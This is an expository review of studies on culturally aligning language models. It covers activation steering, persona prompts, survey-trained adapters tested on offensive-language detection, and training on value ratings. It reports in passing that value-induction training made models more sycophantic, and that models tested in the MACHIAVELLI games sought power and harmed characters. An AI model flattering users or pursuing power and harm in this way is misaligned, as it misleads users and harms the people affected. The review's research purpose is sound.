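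They began by replacing survey questions with decisions, because models often refuse to state a belief or choose the middle of the scale. The question about the importance of religion became a dilemma at work: a company may replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support the policy (A) or oppose it (B). Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the candidate scenarios, and the researchers selected 600 on the ten map topics, set in families, workplaces and legal matters. They read the model's preference from the scores it assigns to "A" and "B" before it produces any text:

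P = e^(score of the secular option) / (e^(score of the secular option) + e^(score of the traditional option))

If the secular option scores 2 and the traditional option scores 1, P is 0.73. On the other axis, the self-expression option replaces the secular one.

To find a direction, Dang and colleagues ran each of 300 scenarios through the model twice, once followed by the secular option and once by the traditional option. They recorded the activations at a given layer, subtracted the traditional activations from the secular ones, and averaged the differences. If the layer had only two activations instead of thousands, the secular text might give (3, 1) and the traditional text (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). When the model is given a new dilemma, the program multiplies the average difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the model's activations. With an average of (2, −1)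 and a strength of 0.5, it would add (1, −0.5). A negative strength pushes the model towards tradition. The researchers intervened at the four layers where this had the most effect, and found that strengths above about 0.6 barely moved the model any further.

Steering worked best when combined with a prompt that described the country's typical answers. For India, Qwen's distance on the map was 3.59 by default, 2.40 with this prompt and 0.63 with both. Llama's distance fell less, from 2.45 to 2.20 and then 1.86. Telling a model only that it was a person born and living in the country had a statistically reliable effect in just one of 12 combinations of model and country.

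These distances make the method look somewhat better than it is. The prompt contained the country's answers on the same ten topics that determine its position on the map, and the researchers chose the steering strength for each country that brought the model closest to that position. However, they chose both the prompt and the steering strength without using the 300 test scenarios. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60.8% to 53.0% for Gemma in the worst case, and by about two to three percentage points for the other models.

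### Why moving one value moves others

When Dang and colleagues steered a model along one axis of the map, it also moved along the other. Their entanglement ratio, the unintended movement divided by the intended movement, averaged 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Steering that moved Llama one unit towards self-expression would also move it about 0.72 units along the traditional-secular axis. Adding the country prompt lowered Llama's ratio to 0.53 but made less difference to the other two.

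Part of this comes from the scenarios. A policy of elective holidays gives religion less of a role and individuals more choice, so the difference between supporting and opposing it contains both. Averaging over many scenarios removes what is specific to each, but keeps whatever secular options tend to have in common, including a preference for autonomy. The models also learned from text by people whose values on the two axes are correlated. Across countries, the correlation is 0.474. If the axes had the same spread, a country one unit further along one would on average be about half a unit further along the other. The models' coupling seems to be stronger than that, though a correlation and an entanglement ratio are not strictly comparable.

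Entanglement is a problem when a country requires different corrections on the two axes. Steering Gemma towards Denmark, with the country prompt in place, moved it closer to Danes on tradition and secularism but further from them on survival and self-expression. The best steering strength also depends on the setting. The strength that brought Qwen close to Mexico overall overshot by 16% on the survival axis in legal dilemmas. A developer building a legal assistant would have to tune the strength on legal cases, even if the target country stayed the same.

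### From survey answers to decisions

The dilemmas are closer to a downstream task than survey questions are, but the target was still a country's position on the survey map. Dang and colleagues tested whether survey answers predict choices in the dilemmas by giving 65 people in Vietnam the ten survey questions and 30 of the dilemmas. Answers about God, authority and homosexuality predicted choices fairly well, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.65. Answers about happiness, petitions, national pride and post-materialism did not predict them reliably. Trust had a correlation of −0.30, the opposite sign to the others, but the researchers still count it among the six topics they consider validated. Steering a model to the right place on the map therefore does not guarantee that it will decide as people in that country would.

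Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, provide better evidence because they compared models with human decisions. In their main test, a model decides whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and its decisions are compared with targets based on millions of human judgments. Adding a paragraph about the country's WVS values to the prompt barely changed the model's decisions. Survey-based prompts can evidently affect moral choices much less than they affect answers to the survey questions they are based on.

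Dao-Sy and colleagues got further with four personas per country, representing young, middle-aged and older people and the country as a whole. For each dilemma, their program measures how strongly the model prefers one option under each persona and moves its decision towards the average. The reasoning behind the method is that a program should trust this average less when the personas disagree. In a simplified model, the best fraction of the shift to apply is

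fraction = d² / (d² + v/N)

where d is the shift that would match the country's true preference, v is the variance between personas and N is their number. With d = 1 and four personas, the fraction is 0.8 if the variance is 1 and 0.5 if it is 4. Nobody knows d in practice, so the program uses an indirect version. It always moves towards the average, and makes a further adjustment only as far as two independent searches agree on it. It also pulls each decision towards earlier ones for the same country.

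Across 20 countries, the method reduced the mismatch with human preferences by 10% to 24% on six open models and by 3% on the smallest. It also beat activation steering. Most of the gain came from the personas and the pull towards earlier decisions. That pull may suit this test particularly well, because the score is based on a country's overall preferences, not on whether any single decision is right.

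The method was also better than the unadapted model at judging whether behaviour fits a country's social norms, which is much closer to a practical task. This suggests that survey data can help with some tasks if a program uses them to adjust each decision. In research on content moderation, *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses the anthropological prompt only as a baseline for other methods, and replaces the detailed description of a respondent with just a nationality.

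## Does survey training improve the detection of offensive language?

Survey training does not reliably improve a model's detection of offensive language, at least among open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the most detailed test, it raised one model's average score and slightly lowered those of three others. For the model that improved, survey answers from another culture worked as well as answers from the target culture.

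### Why one might expect it to help

Countries with similar values seem to resemble each other somewhat in what they find offensive. In *Cultural Compass*, Zhou, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) studied a common problem in content moderation, where a developer has too few labelled posts from one country and has to borrow them from another. They gathered nine datasets, each with annotators from a known country, such as Chile, Turkey or South Korea. They trained a small multilingual model on each dataset and tested it on the other eight, then looked for a way to predict the best dataset to borrow from for each country without training a model on every candidate.

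Existing methods predict this from features of the languages and the datasets. Zhou and colleagues added a comparison of the two countries' scores on Hofstede's six dimensions to three such methods, and all three made better predictions. On a 0-to-100 scale of ranking quality, one improved only from 47.5 to 51.2, but the others improved from 51.7 to 70.3 and from 57.8 to 73.3.

This suggests a link between value surveys and offensive language, but nine datasets are few, and countries with similar values often also share a region and a history. The link is also far from enough to show that survey training improves detection. Zhou and colleagues used the survey scores to choose between sets of labelled posts, and the model then learned from those posts what an insult looks like. Training only on survey answers provides no such examples.

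### Ten adapters and 59 test sets

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues tested survey training directly in *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025). For each of four open models, they used CultureLLM's reworded survey questions to train a separate adapter for each of ten cultures (the nine that Li and colleagues had used, plus Greek). One model was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to continue text. The others were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which were also trained to follow requests.

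Adilazuarda and colleagues used CultureLLM's 59 test sets. They describe all the texts as annotated for offensiveness, but three of the sets are about spam and two are about stance. None of the sets is Greek, although the results include Greek scores.

A typical prompt contains a question about whether a sentence is offensive, followed by two numbered options. The example in the main text specifies a particular country's norms, but the prompts in the appendix don't mention a country. If the researchers used the appendix prompts, only the adapter and the language of the post could have indicated whose norms to apply.

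The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) averaged over the ten cultures, and the share of answers the scoring program could not use.

| Model | F1 untrained | F1 after survey training | Unusable answers untrained | Unusable answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 23.77 | 27.21 | 20.12% | 14.68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 30.00 | 27.98 | 21.20% | 10.82% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 40.43 | 39.22 | 11.75% | 0% |
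| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 49.13 | 48.49 | 6.8% | 0% |

Adilazuarda and colleagues write in their introduction that survey training improves tasks like offensiveness classification. Of these four models, only the base version of Llama improved, and hardly anyone would use a base model to moderate content.

The losses in the other three models are too small to show that training did harm. Adilazuarda and colleagues posted a preprint in May 2025, and their EMNLP version that November has the same survey-only figures but adds how much the results varied over three training runs. The instruction-tuned Llama averaged 29.61 over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.91, so repeating the experiment could easily turn its small loss into a small gain. The same is true of Gemma and Qwen, which had standard deviations of 1.66 and 1.41. More than half of the instruction-tuned Llama's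 loss comes from the Spanish tests, where its score dropped from 39.14 to 25.85.

### Learning the answer format

An answer is unusable if the scoring program can't find a choice in it. In one example, a model was asked whether a Spanish tweet contained hate speech and began to repeat the tweet instead. Without survey training, the instruction-tuned Llama gave an unusable answer about one time in five, and survey training roughly halved that rate.

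Every survey example puts a question under one heading and the chosen option under another, and the test prompts use the same two headings. Training therefore teaches the model to put an option in the right place, regardless of what it learns about Turks or Germans. This is a confound because it can raise the score and be mistaken for better cultural understanding.

Unusable answers can lower a model's F1 score by several points. Suppose a model catches 60 of 100 abusive posts and wrongly flags 60 acceptable ones, which gives an F1 of 55. If 21% of its answers are unusable, spread evenly over the posts, and these posts count as unflagged, it catches about 47 abusive posts, wrongly flags about 47 others, and scores 49. If training cuts the unusable share to 11%, the score rises to 52, even though the model is no better at telling abusive posts from acceptable ones.

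By this reasoning, the three instruction-tuned models should have improved even if they learned nothing about culture. Gemma and Qwen gave no unusable answers after training, but their scores still didn't rise. Perhaps the training made their judgements of the posts slightly worse, which would have cancelled the benefit of the clearer answers. This explanation is uncertain because the F1 scores may have counted unusable answers in either of two ways. The researchers' code replaces them with a default option, but their printed examples count the stray text as the model's choice.

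Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey training makes models better at following instructions but does not necessarily improve their understanding of cultural values. Better answer formatting may explain only part of the base Llama's 3.4-point gain, since its unusable answers fell by just five percentage points. But the rest doesn't seem to come from culture either.

### Whose answers the model learns hardly matters

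Adilazuarda and colleagues also ran every adapter on every culture's test sets, a control that CultureLLM lacked. If survey training taught cultural standards, the Turkish adapter should do better than the German adapter on Turkish posts.

The base Llama shows no such advantage. In the paper's full results table, adapters averaged 26.96 on the culture they were trained for and 27.24 on the others. The 27.21 in the table above is the average over all ten adapters on all ten cultures, so nine tenths of the scores behind it come from adapters tested on a culture they weren't trained for.

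Adilazuarda and colleagues say that training particularly helped with Arabic and Korean. The average rose from 11.96 to 17.22 on the Arabic tests and from 26.14 to 32.65 on the Korean tests. But on the Arabic tests, the Arabic adapter scored only 10.96, less than the untrained model, while the Korean adapter scored 26.78. The Korean adapter was the best of the ten on the Korean tests and on those of six other cultures.

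To sum up such a table in one number, Adilazuarda and colleagues propose the cultural distinctiveness score (C-Dist), which measures how close each culture's own adapter comes to being the best one on that culture's test data. For each culture, they divide the F1 of its own adapter by the highest F1 that any adapter reached on the same tests. C-Dist is the average of these ratios:

C-Dist = (1/n) × sum over the n cultures of (F1 of own adapter / highest F1 of any adapter)

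Here is an invented example with two cultures.

| Adapter | F1 on Turkish posts | F1 on German posts |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 60 | 50 |
| German | 45 | 40 |

The Turkish adapter scores highest on Turkish posts, so its ratio is 60/60 = 1. On German posts, the German adapter scores 40 and the Turkish adapter scores 50, so the German adapter's ratio is 40/50 = 0.8. C-Dist is the average of the two ratios, (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. A C-Dist of 1 means that no other adapter beats a culture's own adapter on that culture's posts.

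With survey training alone, C-Dist was 0.76 for the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.78 for the base version. In the instruction-tuned model, the Spanish adapter did best on the tests for eight of the ten cultures, including Turkish, Arabic and German. The Turkish adapter did best on Korean posts.

However, C-Dist has a serious flaw, because it would give a perfect score to training that changed nothing. If both adapters in the example scored 50 on everything, they would show no cultural difference, but both ratios would be 1 and so would C-Dist. C-Dist can even be high when every adapter is the wrong one for its culture. If the German adapter scored 50 on Turkish posts and the Turkish adapter scored 48, and the reverse held for German posts, C-Dist would be 0.96.

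Qwen's C-Dist of 0.92 is therefore hard to interpret. Qwen may have learned the differences between cultures better than Llama did, or its ten adapters may all have behaved much like the original model, which would fit the small change in Qwen's F1.

Comparing each culture's own adapter with those for other cultures avoids this problem. In the instruction-tuned Llama, a culture's own adapter reached 76% of the best score on average, and an adapter for another culture reached 72%. Every adapter and every test set counts equally in both averages, so the Spanish adapter's strong performance on every test set doesn't bias the comparison. The difference of four percentage points may reflect a little cultural learning, but with ten cultures it could also be chance.

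It is unclear why one adapter does so well everywhere. All ten were trained on the same questions, and their training data differed only in the option numbers used as answers. In the most common test prompts, option 1 means that the post is offensive. An adapter trained on a culture whose typical survey answers include more 1s might therefore flag more posts, and on some test sets that alone would raise F1. Adilazuarda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

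They also trained a joint adapter on the survey answers of all ten cultures. Their sample survey format does not name the culture, so this adapter apparently saw conflicting answers to the same questions without being told which culture gave them. It can hardly have learned how Turks differ from Germans. Yet it raised the instruction-tuned Llama's score from 30.00 to 34.57, that model's best result with survey data alone. It may have done better because it had about ten times as many examples of how to answer.

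### Lower scores on a general knowledge test

Adilazuarda and colleagues also tested the Llama models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in subjects such as mathematics, biology and chemistry. After training on survey answers, the average F1 fell from 35.05 to 33.57 for the base version and from 45.38 to 42.78 for the instruction-tuned version, although ideally the training would not change these scores. Translating the survey questions into each culture's language made little difference for the base version (33.62) and lowered the instruction-tuned version's score slightly further (41.61).

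In the instruction-tuned result, only two of the ten adapters, the Bengali and the Greek, scored above the untrained model, and neither by as much as one point. The average loss of 2.6 points is about three times the standard deviation between training runs, so it is probably real. The researchers describe this result as an improvement in both the preprint and the EMNLP version, but their own figures contradict this.

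The researchers call the effect factual knowledge interference, but it is doubtful whether the models lost any facts. The base Llama's scores ranged from 19.74 with the Turkish adapter to 48.67 with the Bengali one, and a few hundred survey answers from Bangladesh cannot have taught the model enough facts to explain that gap. The researchers also tried a second scoring method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and ignores what it writes. The Bengali adapter then scored 22.53, and all ten adapters fell between 22 and 33. Survey training seems to have changed how the model selects and writes down an option more than what it knows.

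The reason for a wrong answer matters to a developer, who might be able to recover the lost points by changing the prompt or how a program reads the answers. It may not matter much to a user, who gets a wrong answer either way.

The loss may also depend on the model. Li and colleagues tested their versions of GPT-3.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and found no decline on most of these tests.

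### A second test of the same Llama model

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, a later study, found clear gains from survey training in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on some of the same test sets. It compares the untrained model with and without the anthropological prompt, versions trained on the survey answers alone, and versions trained on the answers plus CultureLLM's rewordings. The table shows F1 for the seven tests that concern harmful content. The scores for trained models are averages of five runs.

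| Test | Untrained | Survey answers | With rewordings | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, offensive language | 38.7 | 52.8 | 63.6 | 76.2 |
| Arabic, hate speech | 23.2 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| Turkish, abuse | 50.5 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| Spanish, stereotypes | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.6 | 55.5 |
| Bengali, racism | 50.7 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 49.4 |
| Bengali, threats | 45.7 | 46.4 | 41.1 | 49.3 |
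| Chinese, gender bias | 16.7 | 8.2 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

Survey training considerably improved results on the Arabic, Turkish and Spanish tests, but not consistently on the Bengali and Chinese ones. Scores before the training were low, though. The Turkish test contains 349 abusive posts out of 1,000, so a program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 52 for abusive posts, slightly higher than Llama's score before survey training.

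On all three Arabic and Turkish tests, the prompt did better than either kind of survey training, even though it contains no survey answers. The untrained model could evidently score much higher on these posts than it did by default, and survey training may have been just another way to draw out that ability. The prompt has risks too, since with it the model did not correctly identify any cases of gender bias in the Chinese test.

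One result suggests that it matters whose answers a model learns. A single model trained on the survey answers of all five cultures, without rewordings, scored only 48.3 on detecting Turkish abuse, compared with 63.0 for the model trained on Turkish answers. But with the rewordings, the joint model scored higher than the Turkish one, 68.6 to 65.8. The joint model's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.9.

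The two studies probably disagree about the same Llama model because of their prompts and choice of test sets. Adilazuarda and colleagues averaged over seven Turkish sets, while the later study used two, one of them on spam. The later study also prompted the model to reply with only "1" or "0". Developers can't rely on a gain that depends on such details.

We can conclude little about larger models from either study. A leading commercial model rarely fails to choose between two options, so survey training would have no format problem to fix, and any gain would be better evidence of cultural learning. The results also don't carry over to other kinds of task, such as judging a family dispute, where general values may matter more. For moderation with a model of this size, a developer should try a prompt first and check it on labelled local posts before paying for survey training.

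## Does survey training change judgements, decisions and free-text answers?

Survey training can change how a model judges a personal dispute, at least when the training sharply lowers one value. It has much less effect on the model's free-text answers. The evidence comes mainly from two studies of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one on the answers of Singaporean subgroups and one on ratings of single values.

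Models' questionnaire answers predict their behaviour poorly, which gave reason to doubt that questionnaire training would affect behaviour at all. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard Schwartz questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each option was an action that expressed a different Schwartz value. How highly a model rated the ten values correlated only weakly with how often it chose the matching actions, at 0.32 on average. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found an even weaker correlation, 0.09, between models' descriptions of their own habits, such as adding disclaimers, and people's ratings of what the models wrote. Neither study trained the models, so training that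 changes a model's answers might still change its behaviour.

### Training on Singaporean subgroups

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, started from the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 WVS questions. They grouped the respondents by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by two of these at once, and kept the 98 subgroups with at least 30 members. Each training example contained an instruction to answer as a typical Singaporean with certain traits, such as being Buddhist, followed by a question and its numbered options. The desired output was the number of the option that the subgroup chose most often.

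The test required the model to combine traits that it had seen in training but never together. The 50 training subgroups had either a single trait or sex plus one other trait, such as "Buddhist" or "female and Chinese". The 48 test subgroups each paired two traits other than sex, such as "Chinese and Buddhist" or "Malay and aged 35 to 44".

Average accuracy on the test subgroups rose from 45.0% to 62.4% after training. Five of the seven small models then beat GPT-4.1, which scored 57.4% without this training.

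But the training and test sets contain the same 214 questions, and on 49 of these every subgroup had the same most common answer. A model that learned that Singaporeans rarely see street fights in their neighbourhood would answer that question correctly for every subgroup, whether or not it had seen the subgroup in training, without combining any traits. Tan and colleagues do not report the score of a program that always gives Singapore's most common answer regardless of subgroup, which would be a useful comparison.

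*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports such a baseline for a harder test, with 15 WVS questions for training, six different ones for testing, and respondents from 12 countries. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B from 38.4% to 52.9%, but giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%. A gain of 14.5 points can therefore leave a model about as accurate as a rule that ignores who is answering. The percentages aren't comparable with the Singaporean ones, because Ziaei's models had to match individual respondents.

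Survey training can nevertheless teach a model something about groups. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports better predictions of how opinions are distributed in subgroups, on topics and in survey families absent from the training data, although these are still predictions of survey answers.

### From option numbers to free text

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the training changed what the models wrote. They asked each model to answer conversationally, explain its reasoning and say which option it leaned towards. Another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, judged each answer against GPT-4.1's answer to the same prompt. The judge was given the subgroup's most common survey answer and picked a winner, or a tie, for value alignment, for how convincingly the answer fitted the persona, and overall. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The judge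 compared each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second answer.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in value win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 68.5% | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 50.8% | 0.0 |
| SEA-LION-v3-8B | 53.0% | 64.2% | +1.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 42.7% | 45.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2% | 66.1% | +2.5 |
| Sailor2-8B | 35.6% | 72.0% | +8.2 |
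| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 44.0% | 69.6% | +1.2 |

The win rate for value alignment rose by only 2.2 points on average, and more than half of that gain came from Sailor2, a model built for South-East Asian languages. The overall win rate rose by 1.1 points, and the overall change was not statistically significant for three of the seven models.

Survey training had little effect on Sailor2's written answers. When asked to pick a number, Sailor2 gave the subgroup's answer 72% of the time, far more often than GPT-4.1, but its written answers had a win rate of only 42% against GPT-4.1 on value alignment after training. If it had taken the same positions in writing, it should have won more than half the time.

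Tan and colleagues checked the judge model against three people who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for at least five years, and who assessed 100 comparisons. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Their version gives half credit when one side picks a winner and the other picks a tie. For value alignment, the judge agreed with people (0.63) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.61). For the persona, agreement was much lower, at 0.32 between the judge and people and 0.39 between people, so the average fall of 0.6 points in the persona win rate after training is weak evidence of a real change.

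The judge could also be lenient. In an example that Tan and colleagues print in full, the persona is a Buddhist woman, and the question is whether the government should have the right to collect information about people without their knowledge. The subgroup's most common answer was "definitely should not", but GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B both leaned towards "probably should". The judge found both reasonably well aligned and declared a tie. A win rate therefore doesn't show how often a model takes the subgroup's position.

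Even so, this was an easy test of transfer, because the free-text prompt repeated a question from the training data and listed its answer options. Someone asking for advice about a parent who objects to their marriage would not include a survey question or a list of possible answers.

### Did some subgroups gain more than others?

Tan and colleagues report that training narrowed the accuracy gaps between subgroups but widened the gaps in the size of errors. An answer's error is its distance from the subgroup's most common answer, as a share of the scale, so answering 3 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 is an error of 0.5. They measured each gap in relative terms:

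gap = (highest subgroup score − lowest subgroup score) / highest subgroup score

The average accuracy gap fell from 0.240 to 0.179, but the average error gap grew from 0.280 to 0.336. Tan and colleagues suggest that training favours subgroups whose values fit what the model had already learned.

However, this measure would produce the same pattern if every subgroup gained equally. If two subgroups start with accuracies of 40% and 50%, the gap is 10/50, or 0.20. When both gain 17 points, the gap shrinks to 10/67, or 0.15. If the subgroups instead start with errors of 0.30 and 0.22, the gap is 0.08/0.30, or 0.27. When both errors fall by 0.10, the gap grows to 0.08/0.20, or 0.40.

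Whether training made the models fairer depends on the measure. Averaged over the seven models, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups defined by both age and ethnicity grew from 10.8 to 12.5 points after training, while the difference in error shrank from 0.081 to 0.070.

It is clearer that the same groups still had the lowest accuracy after training. Before training, the models were better at imitating Singaporeans who were young, male, Chinese or Christian. Accuracy for Malays aged 55 to 64 rose from 39.7% to 55.2% but remained the lowest for any combination of age and ethnicity. Accuracy for Chinese Singaporeans aged 25 to 34 rose from 48.5% to 67.7%, the highest.

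### Lowering one value at a time

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on ratings changes moral judgements. The figures below are from the revised version of the study unless the text mentions the first. The experiment changes one Schwartz value at a time and uses neither country profiles nor answers from human respondents.

For the training data, a language model wrote first-person statements that express a value, for example by saying that honest communication builds trust. Nie and colleagues put these statements into differently worded templates that ask for a rating from 1 to 6, which made about 16,000 examples in the first version. They recorded how the original model rated each statement. To lower Security, they replaced the ratings of all Security statements with a low number such as 1 and left the other ratings unchanged. They trained a separate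 adapter for each value on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Falcon3-7B.

They also trained a control model on the same examples with the original ratings. The control and the Security model get the same practice at reading the templates and answering with one digit, so any difference between them must come from the altered ratings.

The training worked well on the survey itself. When the models rated new statements about the target value, their ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

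### How Probability Gain measures a changed verdict

For the moral judgements, Nie and colleagues used 2,902 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model can answer that the writer was in the wrong or was not, or give a neutral answer. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most central to the conflict. It also predicted the verdicts of someone who cares a lot about that value and someone who cares little about it.

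One post is by a person who has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. According to the labels, somebody who values security highly would say the writer was not in the wrong, and somebody who values it little would blame the writer. Lowering Security should therefore make the model more likely to blame the writer.

Probability Gain measures this movement from the probabilities that the model assigns to the three verdicts:

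gain = change in P(low) − change in P(high) + 0.5 × change in P(third)

P(low) is the probability of the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, P(high) is the probability of the verdict expected from someone who cares a lot about it, and P(third) is the probability of the remaining verdict. The figures below are invented.

| Verdict on the refused loan | Control model | Security lowered | Change |
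|---|---|---|---|
| In the wrong (low) | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 |
| Not in the wrong (high) | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Neutral (third) | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |

The gain is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.19, or 19 points. Only 10 points of probability moved, but a point that moves from the high verdict to the low one counts twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The model's most likely verdict stayed the same, so a gain of 19 points doesn't mean that the model changed its verdict in 19% of disputes.

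Giving half credit for the third verdict is somewhat arbitrary, but when Nie and colleagues removed it, the average gains changed by about one point or less.

Two paid annotators checked 290 of GPT-4o's labels on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they rated the choice of value 4.1 and the predicted verdicts 4.4, so the labels seem sensible. However, the annotators rated labels they had already been shown, and the verdicts are still predictions about what people with certain values would say. An experiment with human verdicts would have to measure people's values first and then ask them about the disputes.

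### Which values carried over to the disputes

Training on ratings moved all three models in the expected direction, and Qwen3 moved furthest. The table shows average gains in points for this method and two others that Nie and colleagues tried.

| Method | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | 5.02 | 10.54 | 18.33 |
| Preference training | 1.15 | −3.48 | 0.33 |
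| Steering the attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.73 | 1.17 |
| Steering the layer outputs | −0.83 | 0.92 | −0.33 |

The shifts behind these averages differ widely between values. Lowering Security moved Qwen3 by 60.7 points on the 500 disputes about that value, and without those disputes its average would be 9.5. Self-direction, Achievement, Benevolence and Universalism also shifted verdicts in the expected direction in every model, by between 3 and 40 points. The averages also depend on the set-up. In the first version, which divided the values into 20 narrower ones, they were 0.9, 2.9 and 11.4 points.

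Survey training on Conformity did not carry over to judgements in any of the three models, with gains of −3.6 for Falcon3, −2.4 for Llama and −3.0 for Qwen3. Qwen3 had learned to rate conformity as unimportant. It rated new Conformity statements 3.1 points lower after training, a bigger drop than its average for the ten values, but it did not become more lenient or severe in the way the labels predicted. Training on Tradition did not carry over either, although that result is weak because it rests on only 31 disputes.

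The control model shows that practice with the format doesn't explain the successes, but a general shift in severity still could. If rating Security statements as unimportant made Qwen3 more likely to blame people in any dispute, it would score well wherever the low verdict was blame. Testing the Security model on disputes about other values would help distinguish a change in values from a change in severity.

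Training the models to give a value high ratings changed their verdicts much less than training them to give it low ratings. When Nie and colleagues trained for high ratings, verdicts moved in the intended direction by 0.6 points for Falcon3, 3.6 for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen3. The models may already have rated most of the statements highly, which would have left little room for change.

### Why preference training and steering did so little

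For preference training, Nie and colleagues used direct preference optimisation. They paired each statement with one that expressed an opposing view, and trained the model to prefer the opposing statement for the value they wanted to lower. For activation steering, they used the difference between the model's activations for the two statements. On average, both methods left the verdicts almost unchanged, except that preference training moved Llama's verdicts the wrong way.

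This result is weak evidence against preference training in general, because it may depend on what the pairs contain. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, applied the same method to pairs of complete chatbot replies in which only one reply expressed a given value, such as honesty or curiosity. The trained models then expressed that value more often when they wrote essays and other texts on political issues. Whole replies show a model how to express a value in conversation, which isolated statements and ratings do not. However, training for one value also brought out others, sometimes conflicting ones, and training for any of the tested values made the models more validating and sycophantic.

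### Action-oriented wording transfers better

Nie and colleagues suspected that Conformity failed because of how its statements were worded. Some values tend to appear in the training data as restraint, deference or keeping things as they are (e.g. "obey", "accept" and "preserve"), while others appear as things a person sets out to do (e.g. "choose", "create" and "help").

To test this, they had a language model rewrite statements while preserving the value. Under one set of instructions, the model turned restraint or acceptance into something the speaker does, chooses, organises or protects. "I accept my family's customs" might become "I organise my family's New Year dinner every year" (an invented example). Under the reverse instructions, it turned active statements into the form "X is important to me". Training on action-oriented wording carried over to the Reddit disputes, but training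 on constraint-oriented wording did not.

The likely reason is that the disputes are about what somebody did. A model trained to rate organising the family dinner as unimportant learns about an action that could appear in such a post. But the rewritten statement is also more specific than the original, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of describing an action from the effect of adding concrete detail.

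The first version of the study suggests that transfer depends on content as well as wording. Its statements on interpersonal conformity were about manners, such as saying please and thank you, whereas the posts with that label were about personal boundaries and complicated relationships. Its statements on dependability were about keeping promises and being there for friends, as were many of the posts, and that value transferred in all three models.

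If the effect of wording also holds for real surveys, training on the WVS may transfer badly, because its questions about how important family or God is in the respondent's life are close to the wording that transferred badly. Rewriting these questions to ask about actions would be easy, but the rewriter would have to guess the answers, because a respondent who says that family is very important hasn't said whether they would lend a cousin money.

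### Achievement and Power in text games

The first version of the study also tested decisions in MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based adventure games in which a player can gain points by seeking power or harming others. Each trained model played the games five times, choosing among numbered actions. Scores are scaled so that a player acting at random gets 100. In these tests, Nie and colleagues changed several values at once.

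On Qwen3, the most effective combination lowered the two Power values, dominance and wealth, to 1 and Achievement to 3, and set concern for others fairly high. Power-seeking fell from 128 to 102 and harm to other characters from 194 to 102, while the game score stayed about the same. A second combination set care and concern for others even higher and lowered dominance, but did not change wealth or Achievement. It barely changed power-seeking (128) or harm (190). Lowering Achievement and the desire for wealth may therefore have mattered more than raising concern for others, but the evidence is mixed because a third combination also left both unchanged and still reduced harm to 141.

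One combination of values raised Power and Achievement and made obeying rules unimportant. Under it, Llama's power-seeking rose from 94 to 101 and its moral violations from 89 to 99, as expected. Llama did not win more points, although Nie and colleagues had designed the combination for that purpose. Falcon3 hardly changed under any combination.

### When does training on ratings carry over?

Transfer is clearest when the model chooses between fixed options. In the games, the model answers with a number, as it does in the survey training. In the Reddit disputes, Nie and colleagues compare the probabilities of three set verdicts, which also reveals shifts too small to change the verdict. The Singaporean models had to express their values in prose, where a slight shift is easily lost.

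To affect a task, survey training also has to change a value that the task depends on. Whether it is wrong to refuse a friend a loan, for example, depends on how much financial security matters. Survey training gave no dependable gain in moderation, which may be because judging whether a post is abusive depends largely on what its words mean to local readers. Even in people, general values only weakly predict particular choices.

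Nie and colleagues trained their models much more strongly than Tan and colleagues did, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 100 times as high and up to ten passes through the data instead of one. Stronger training might have changed the Singaporean models' prose more, but it also has a drawback, since scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points on average in the study by Nie and colleagues.

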